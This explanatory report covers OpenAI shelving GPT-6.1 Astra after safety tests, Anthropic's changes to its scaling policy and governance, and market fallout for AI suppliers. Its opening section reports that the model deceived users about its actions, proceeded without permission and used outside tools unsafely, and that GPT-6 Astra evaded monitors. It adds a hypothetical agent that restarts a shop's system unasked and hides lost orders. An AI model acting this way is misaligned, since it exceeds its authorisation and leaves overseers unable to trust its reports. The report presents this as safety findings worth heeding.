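OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the company confirmed that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

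It had also become more deceptive and worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Suppose a shop asks such an agent to find out why its payment system is slow. The agent restarts the system without asking, loses an hour of orders, and reports only that it has fixed the problem. The shop can't recover the orders because it doesn't know they existed.

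Jain said that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent. The tests therefore counted against a trait that would have helped the model sell, which makes the GPT-6.1 delay better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than most delays.

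OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and Jain explained the decision to the press. If the company followed its framework's procedure, its top leadership could have rejected the safety advice and released the model. The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than its predecessor at | Hacking, and staying within its instructions | Long tasks without help, and writing |
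| Worse than its predecessor at | Being monitored | Honesty about its actions, and staying within its instructions |
| OpenAI's decision | Released September 3 with extra monitoring | Shelved by September 28 |

OpenAI evidently doesn't shelve every model that gets worse on a safety measure. One reason it released GPT-6 Astra but shelved GPT-6.1 may be that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, while GPT-6.1's faults were the kind that ordinary users would run into. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because GPT-6 was a major release it had been working toward all summer, and shelving it would have cost much more than shelving GPT-6.1, an update due about a month later.

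### What the decision may have cost

OpenAI's sales were flat in October and November. If they had grown as fast as its forecast required, the company would have taken in about $1 billion more, or 3% of its revenue for the year. That figure is closer to an upper limit on the lost sales than an estimate, because nobody knows whether customers would have liked GPT-6.1. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and didn't lift sales that month.

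The damage could last longer if customers moved to a rival while they waited. The decision may also be one reason OpenAI sought a lower valuation from investors in October, though falling AI shares would probably have lowered the valuation anyway.

An earlier safety delay cost OpenAI less because the model was free. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download and run. Altman pointed out that a company can't take such a model back once it is public. OpenAI released the model a few weeks later, in August 2025. The delay shows some caution but is little evidence of what OpenAI does when caution is expensive.

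Releasing GPT-6.1 could have been expensive too. If the model had caused serious damage each week for one in 100,000 of Codex's 20 million users, OpenAI would have had 200 such cases a week. Suppose a scandal would cut OpenAI's sales by a tenth for a year, or $5 billion. Shelving the model would then be worth $1 billion in lost sales if releasing it raised the chance of a scandal by more than 20 percentage points. An executive who cared only about money could have shelved GPT-6.1 on those numbers, especially two months after the Hugging Face breach.

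### Other reasons to hold the model back

OpenAI was short of computing power that month. By September 11 it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because GPT-6 Astra was so heavily used, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A better model would have attracted still more use, but the shortage is a weak explanation for not releasing GPT-6.1. Unless GPT-6.1 cost much more to run, OpenAI could have given it to existing subscribers in place of GPT-6.

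OpenAI's executives may have had the government in mind. In June the Trump administration had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1. The same day, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI clearly used the moment for publicity, but that explains the timing of the announcement better than the decision to hold back GPT-6.1, since it could have published its proposals and still released the model.

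OpenAI also faced pressure from its own staff. Employees had resigned, and former researchers' warnings about AI were spreading widely. Some current researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear reaction and called for labs to coordinate on slowing down. OpenAI has a commercial reason to listen to its researchers, since they are hard to replace and can find work at rivals.

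*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision, which appears to have been its own, but Jackson objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection is stronger because OpenAI has decided to release some such products and withhold others, and outsiders mostly learned its reasons from interviews afterwards.

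OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Twelve days later it called for shared limits on how far AI may advance before developers show that their safeguards work. It said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Shared rules would remove much of that disadvantage by holding rivals back as well. They would also suit OpenAI because it was losing customers to those rivals. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first limit or the evidence a lab would need to pass it.

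### Does revenue drive OpenAI's releases?

| Case | Does it support the claim? | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's testing, 2024 | Yes. OpenAI fixed the date before it had the results. | Rivalry with Google, whatever the effect on sales |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes. Popularity with users outweighed testers' doubts. | OpenAI had no test for flattery. |
| Rule about rivals' releases, 2025 | Slightly. It allows weaker safeguards. | Strict safeguards prevent less misuse when a rival has none. |
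| Training pause, 2026 | No, though most of the cost fell on future products. | OpenAI's framework, and the shock of the breach |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Unclear. OpenAI released it although it was harder to monitor. | It behaved better than its predecessor in most other tests. |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No. OpenAI gave up a product shortly before launch. | Fear of a scandal, pressure from staff and government |

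The evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports the modest claim that OpenAI put launching first when warnings were vague or tests were unfinished. None of these cases shows executives releasing a model they believed was dangerous because they needed the money. The evidence from 2026 is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that OpenAI always puts revenue first. It needed rapid growth that autumn but still gave up the model that was supposed to help.

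The most likely reason for the change is that mistakes had become more serious. OpenAI could begin withdrawing a flattering chatbot within three days, but it can't undo a break-in at another company. If so, OpenAI may stay careful about faults that could cause a public disaster but still be tempted to overlook those that do slower or less visible harm, such as a model telling people what they want to hear.

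OpenAI could also give up GPT-6.1 fairly easily because it had plenty of cash and expected to have a better model within weeks. The choice would be harder if a major release failed its tests in early 2027, just before the company had to show investors new growth in a prospectus.

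## Anthropic's safety commitments under commercial pressure

Anthropic has given up sales for safety, but it has refused to promise anything that could put it behind its rivals. It has withheld its strongest hacking model from most buyers, and it lost federal agencies as customers because it wouldn't lift its limits on surveillance and weapons. In February 2026, however, it dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful companies take the lead. About five months later, OpenAI paused its training after a break-in.

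### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed dangerous abilities that a model might develop, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set stricter safeguards for each higher level of ability. If the models reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

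Under its old framework, if a new model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, Anthropic could not release it or train stronger models until its filter blocked enough of the requests for such help. Delays would have meant lost sales, so managers had a reason to finish the filter early. Anthropic (2026) says the rule did have this effect. To meet it, the company built more accurate filters against chemical and biological weapons, and its stricter safeguards took effect in May 2025.

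Anthropic's promise had an exception that at first covered only an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. From October 2024, the exception let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in 2025. Many people still took Anthropic's promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

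### What Anthropic removed and added

The version of February 24, 2026 left existing safeguards in place but weakened the commitments about future models.

| | Before | From February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause |
| Protection against theft by state-backed hackers | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
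| AI that can do AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A similar argument is only recommended, once a model can double the pace of AI progress |
| Hacking ability | Under assessment | Not mentioned |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for later levels | A public "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Mainly on each new model | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

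Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still requires a delay in two cases, both involving models that can double the pace of AI progress. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are contained, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. In April the company clarified that it may also pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but the clarification doesn't require it to.

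The first case may soon matter. In October, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though METR used a later baseline period than the framework does. But OpenAI says its own agents already do the work of a research intern, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second case depends on rivals proving that their models are safe. In a close race between labs that can't prove this, neither duty to delay would apply.

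The risk reports are the main replacement for the pause. Anthropic must admit in them when it thinks a model poses a serious risk, even if it goes ahead with the model. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve it too.

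Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work in these reports. It must get an outside review only if a report both covers a model that can double the pace of progress and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. In a September essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

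### Would pausing alone hand over the lead?

Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what all the labs do. If one stopped while the others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

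How much a pause costs depends on its length. METR's time horizon for the best public models doubles about every 3.6 months. If two labs start level and one stops for *m* months, the other's time horizon ends up longer by a factor of

$$2^{m/3.6}.$$

A lab that pauses for two weeks falls about 9% behind its rival in time horizon. If it pauses for six months, its rival's time horizon becomes more than three times as long as its own. Anthropic's argument against pausing is therefore strong for a long pause but weak for a short one. OpenAI paused for two weeks and still released GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. The new framework doesn't commit Anthropic to even a short pause if rivals keep going.

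Anthropic also gave reasons that don't depend on rivals. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Some safeguards for later levels may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a level, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

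On February 10, Anthropic judged that its Opus 4.6 model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was getting hard to rule out. Two weeks later it removed that threshold. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic dropped the threshold just before reaching it, though the change saved the company little work at the time. Crossing the threshold would first have required a written case about the model's risks, and Anthropic had already published a similar report on Opus 4.6.

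A larger problem with Anthropic's argument is that it can justify almost any profitable release. If the world is safer with Anthropic in front, then anything that keeps it in front, including revenue, is good for safety. Nobody can tell from the February decision alone whether the company was protecting its safety work or its sales.

### The critics and the November statement

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report that calls a risk unacceptable and then defends the release will get less attention. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic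 had broken its commitments and no longer expected it to do anything that would much interfere with its business plans.

If the labs can't stop alone, Anthropic should press hard for rules that stop them together. Amodei did so in September, a month after Anthropic insisted it didn't need to slow down. His essay called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Anthropic committed on its own to only one step, giving outside evaluators the access that employees have. Altman promised to give the same access and Musk agreed with the essay, but President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" two days later.

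On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. In the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

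According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, one of the center's three charges is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The prospectus contains both the warning and the claim of an advantage.

Anthropic did weaken its framework, as the statement also charges, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because Anthropic published a long explanation on the day of the change.

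The evidence is mixed on the remaining charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined a leaked bill that the company had drafted and found it stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought it might be no better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The signatories agree about Anthropic but not about what it should do instead. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, has long campaigned to slow AI development, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. It singles out Anthropic for claiming to be safer, but doesn't argue that the rivals are safer.

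Amodei had defended the company a month earlier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument for a "race to the top", in which a careful lab pushes its rivals to match it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence for this. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had held back Mythos for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled companies. These examples are useful because both decisions cost Anthropic sales.

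### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Since November 9, Anthropic has sold its most capable model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, and anyone can buy it. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model.

A shortage of computing power could explain part of the earlier four-month delay. Suppose all of a lab's chips are busy, and each earns $2 an hour running an old model. If a new model would earn $3, holding it back costs the lab $1 an hour per chip, because each chip still earns $2. Anthropic was short of capacity for much of 2026, so the delay probably cost it much less than Mythos could have earned on spare chips.

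But if Anthropic were only short of chips, it would sell to whoever pays most, and instead it chooses customers by what they do. A shortage also can't explain why Anthropic still sells some customers Fable but refuses them Mythos. The two should cost about the same to run, so the refusal saves no computing power.

Concern for its reputation is a better rival explanation for why Anthropic restricted Mythos. A model too dangerous to sell freely sounds impressive, and a bank may prefer a supplier that keeps hacking tools away from criminals. Anthropic would also take much of the blame if a customer used Mythos in a major attack. It warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company interested only in long-term profit might therefore restrict Mythos too.

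The restriction also now costs Anthropic little revenue, because ordinary customers can buy the same model under the name Fable. The four months are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because it was giving up sales of its strongest model while customers switched easily between labs. The February framework no longer mentions hacking, so none of its thresholds required Anthropic to hold Mythos back because of hacking risks.

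### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

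In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

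Scarce computing power doesn't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request for fewer limits on its use of Claude, because Anthropic could have agreed without supplying any more computing. Scarcity did reduce the financial loss from losing the government as a customer, since Anthropic could sell the same capacity to others.

Anthropic may have expected its stand to please its staff and businesses that want a supplier with principles. But an official label as a security risk is unlikely to reassure business customers. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and says customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the order, so any such losses were small compared with its growth. Anthropic couldn't have known that in February, and it kept its limits after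 the designation had made the financial cost clear. This is stronger evidence than Mythos that Anthropic will lose money on principle.

The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning about pauses. If a careful lab should keep training because a careless one would otherwise take its place, it arguably shouldn't refuse the Pentagon, which can buy a model with fewer limits from someone else. Anthropic could reply that it is responsible for what its own model does, even if another lab's model would do the same, but it could have given the same reason for keeping its promise to pause.

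The decisions most likely differed because they put different things at risk. Losing federal customers reduced Anthropic's sales but did not make its models worse, whereas with a long pause it would have lost its place among the leading labs. OpenAI made a similar choice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a product but continuing to work on the next one.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its prospectus that profit isn't its only goal. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It warns that this may reduce its profits. It also says that safety attracts customers.

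Competition can help Anthropic when it adopts some safeguards and hurt it when it adopts others. A business will pay for an agent that doesn't leak its data or delete its files. But it gains little from a six-month delay that protects the public from a biological attack, and it may switch to a competitor in the meantime.

Anthropic's shareholders have accepted in advance that safety may cost them money, but the company has also told them that it won't slow down, the most expensive kind of sacrifice, unless its rivals do too. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus commits Anthropic to outside evaluators but makes the rest of Amodei's plan depend on agreement across the industry.

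Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Nolan was struck by its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that it covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A company writes its risk factors partly to protect itself from shareholder lawsuits, so even a frank prospectus would leave out most of what the public needs to know.

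### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic has five classes of shares and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |
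| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Outside shareholders have almost no power to overturn a safety decision. Even if they all voted together, the founders would outvote them 50.1% to 49.9%, and the Trust would still choose most of the directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from shareholder pressure.

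Shareholders can still sell, but Anthropic has enough cash to ignore a falling share price for longer than OpenAI could.

The public benefit duty only weakly constrains Anthropic's directors. It lets them put safety ahead of profit without breaking their duty to shareholders, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance. Someone harmed by a Claude model can't use the duty to challenge the model's release.

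The Trust is the main check on the founders. Its members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can replace most of the board, which can replace Amodei. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The Trust would gain control only after enough founders had left. Mowshowitz sees its role as good corporate governance, with no particular focus on AI safety.

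The employees could therefore decide a serious dispute between the founders and the Trust. Many joined because they worry about AI, and they might support a pause that the founders opposed. But they also own shares that would lose value if the company fell behind. The founders have the same conflict of interest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a report that Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, but at the offer price that stake would be worth roughly $30 billion.

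The structure therefore protects safety decisions well from outside shareholders but only weakly from the founders. It does not protect them from competition, which was Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the promise to pause. The company did so nine months before it had any public shareholders. Under the framework, the board approves such changes after consulting the Trust, and neither body prevented this one.

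Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report without needing the founders' or employees' votes, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The board could remove the Trust's power to request reviews by changing the framework again, but the Trust could respond by replacing most of the board, unless the founders and employees acted together to stop it.

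## What a missed target does to lenders, suppliers and markets

Investors sold shares in AI labs' suppliers on December 4, 2026, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had stalled. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in the companies that build for the labs fell much further. The table combines figures from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* and Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026).

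| Company | Business | Share price on December 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | -12.2% |
| Nebius | Neocloud | -11.5% |
| Oracle | Cloud and database company | -9.5% |
| AMD | Chips | About -8% |
| Broadcom | Chips | Almost -8% |
| Nvidia | Chips | -7.8% |
| Anthropic | Rival lab | +4.1% |

Investors had other bad news besides OpenAI's. Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for its quarterly filing, two weeks after Reuters reported that regulators were examining possible accounting problems there. Senators had just questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the suspected diversion of its chips, which made investors fear tighter export controls. Employers had unexpectedly cut 6,000 jobs in November. Bitcoin fell more than 4% on worries that quantum computers could break its encryption, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股领跌美股市场*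 (2026).

These other causes don't fit the pattern of the falls very well. Nvidia's problems should have hurt Nvidia most, but the neoclouds fell further. Nvidia finances some neoclouds, so its troubles may explain part of their fall. Interest rates on government bonds went down that day, which normally helps companies with large debts.

Anthropic's rise suggests that investors expected customers to switch labs rather than stop buying AI. Technology analyst Luke Lango told Kiplinger that demand had probably shifted, though he also called the report "arguably the worst news" since the sell-off began. There was little sign of wider panic. Most American shares were rising during the day, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), and all three main indexes still ended the week higher.

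### From a lab's shortfall to a lender's loss

No one has reported that OpenAI had missed a payment to any of these companies. Investors were pricing in what might happen later. A lab that misses its forecast raises less money or accepts a down round. It then has less to spend on computing, so it asks its suppliers to deliver later or accept smaller payments. By December OpenAI had reached only the first of these steps, a smaller funding round.

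A supplier that agrees to wait still has to pay its own landlords and lenders. If it can't find another tenant, it has to borrow more, sell shares or miss a payment. It will probably also cancel orders for new chips, so the chipmaker loses sales. Lenders that lose money on one data center may then charge all the others more, even those whose tenants are doing well.

A simplified example shows how little has to go wrong. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan, which it repays in equal instalments over five years. A lab rents the chips for $3 billion a year, and running them costs $0.5 billion. If the loan is *L*, the interest rate *r* and the term *n* years, the yearly instalment is

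$$\frac{L\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}.$$

| Interest rate | Yearly instalment | Left over at full rent | Largest rent cut the neocloud can absorb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | $1.95bn | $0.55bn | 18% |
| 14% | $2.33bn | $0.17bn | 6% |

If the neocloud loses its tenant and quickly finds another that pays 15% less, it can still repay the loan at 7% interest but not at 14%.

The lender can seize the chips if the neocloud stops paying, but chips lose value quickly. If these lose 30% a year, they will be worth $4.9 billion after two years, $0.2 billion less than the neocloud would still owe at the lower interest rate. The lender would lose more if other lenders were selling seized chips at the same time.

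### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle is probably the most exposed large company. It signed a $300 billion data center deal with OpenAI in 2025, which the Wall Street Journal reported would run for about five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, or two-thirds of the $90 billion minimum Oracle (2026) forecasts for its total revenue in the financial year to May 2027.

The rating agency S&P estimated in July that OpenAI accounted for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue. By the end of August the total had grown to $664 billion, and *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of that at about 45%. Both estimates come to around $300 billion, so they probably reflect much the same contract.

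Oracle has to pay for the buildings whether or not OpenAI uses them. It had $129.5 billion of debt in its latest annual accounts, about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, according to Euronext. It had also signed about $260 billion of data center leases that had yet to start. The leases it had signed by the time of its December 2025 accounts run for 15 to 19 years. Even if OpenAI pays every bill for five years, Oracle will need a paying customer for those buildings for at least another ten.

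In July S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and admitted it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest. PPC Land reports that S&P expected Oracle to spend almost $42 billion more cash than it brought in during the current financial year, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion.

One more cut would put Oracle's bonds below investment grade, making them junk. Some funds can't hold junk bonds and would have to sell, according to Wallstreetcn's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* (2026). S&P might make that cut if it expected Oracle's debt to stay above 4.5 times earnings, and its forecast for this financial year is already in the mid-fours. It might also do so if its view of the AI industry worsened. Moody's, another rating agency, still had Oracle one level higher in November but with a negative outlook, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级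 维持负面展望* (2026).

Bond investors were already treating Oracle as riskier than its rating implies. In July its ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5%, close to junk-bond yields, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. By mid-November, the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default was about 3% of the insured amount, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier, Dubitsky reports. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies a default risk of about 5% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because the insurance's sellers want a profit.

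Dubitsky has argued since December 2025 that Oracle's debt could be downgraded to junk, and S&P's view has moved closer to his. He thinks Oracle's credit rating should be about six levels lower. He also reports that an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data center in New Mexico was trading at 90 cents on the dollar.

But Oracle is still profitable. It earned $4.7 billion in the quarter to August, as revenue grew 30%. It also raised $20 billion by selling shares. S&P expects its cash flow to turn positive by the 2029 financial year, but that forecast depends heavily on OpenAI, and S&P calls the profitability of AI data centers "opaque".

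### CoreWeave, SoftBank and Nvidia

CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). In the third quarter, it had revenue of $3.66 billion and operating income of $207 million, which covered only about a quarter of its $846 million in interest costs.

CoreWeave constantly needs new financing, so it can be hurt long before a customer defaults. It expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its revenue. Its chief financial officer said in November that at current yields the parent company wouldn't issue more unsecured debt, which has no assets pledged to the lender, through 2027. CoreWeave plans instead to take a loan tied to its customers' contracts. The yield discussed in early talks was 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds pay.

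The lower rate shows how much lenders value the customers' promises. So if a customer looks weaker, CoreWeave may have to pay a higher rate on its next loan, even if that customer is still paying its rent.

OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's contracts has probably fallen. In November 2025 OpenAI had committed up to $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave's statement on Business Wire. That was at most 40% of CoreWeave's $55.6 billion backlog at the time. The backlog has since grown to $132.5 billion, so the same commitments would now be at most 17% of it. OpenAI may have signed more contracts since then, but CoreWeave also serves Meta and other customers. CoreWeave's shares still fell further than Oracle's on December 4, perhaps because it has less income from other businesses and needs lenders more urgently.

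SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is exposed to a missed target because it is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. In July Wallstreetcn relayed a report that a loan to SoftBank backed by OpenAI shares had shrunk from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders couldn't easily value a private company.

A down round could hurt such a borrower immediately. Suppose an investor borrows $6 billion against $20 billion of a lab's shares and agrees to keep the loan at or below 40% of their value. If a new round values the shares at $14 billion, the limit falls to $5.6 billion, and the investor must repay $400 million or pledge more collateral. It may have to sell shares in other companies to raise the cash, even if the lab is still paying all its suppliers. OpenAI hasn't had a down round, and its latest asking price is well above its March valuation.

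Nvidia mainly risks losing future sales, because it usually gets paid when it delivers its chips. But it has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. That equals about five months of CoreWeave's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The order could get CoreWeave through the loss of one tenant, but it is far too small to protect it if many leave.

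### Who else would rent the computers?

OpenAI's $130 billion of cash is the strongest protection for its suppliers in 2027, because it gives them time to find other tenants or slow construction before OpenAI runs short of money.

A supplier can also ask for money in advance. Oracle says its newer AI customers often pay before it buys the chips, or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. These arrangements move the risk from the cloud company to the lab and its investors. A lab that pays in advance runs out of cash sooner if its sales disappoint.

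Exit clauses can also shift losses from a lab to the owner of the computers it rents. The Colossus lease lets either Anthropic or SpaceX leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can avoid paying for computers it doesn't need, but SpaceX would then have to find a new tenant. Oracle's leases may be much harder to exit. S&P worries that if OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might have to keep the buildings or rent them out on worse terms.

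Finding another tenant is fairly easy when one lab is losing customers to another. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, or $20 billion a year at that pace. Renting that capacity from Oracle would have filled about a third of what OpenAI's contract covers in an average year. But Anthropic is already replacing its short-term capacity with long-term contracts, so it may need much less by the time Oracle has space to fill.

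If demand for AI fell generally, many companies would be trying to rent out spare computing capacity at once. S&P points out that SpaceX already rents out its computers and that Meta might do the same. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their empty capacity themselves, whereas Oracle relies more on outside customers.

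Even the strongest companies will have less spare cash. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that all six of the biggest data center builders will spend more cash than they bring in in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Interest rates make that shortfall more expensive to finance. The ten-year US government bond yielded about 5% on December 4, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate again within days.

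It is also getting harder to see who would bear a loss. S&P Global Ratings reports growing use of separate companies set up to own data centers, and of residual value guarantees. With such a guarantee, a technology company promises to pay the difference if a building is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. If the agreed amount is $10 billion and the building is worth $6 billion, the technology company owes $4 billion, probably at a time when its own data centers have lost value too.

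Oracle and Broadcom were due to report results in the week after the sell-off. CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026) calls these results the next test of whether OpenAI's slowdown has reached its suppliers. The results may come too early to show much, because cloud companies book revenue under contracts they signed long before, and OpenAI can still afford to pay.

### Official warnings and the growth of debt

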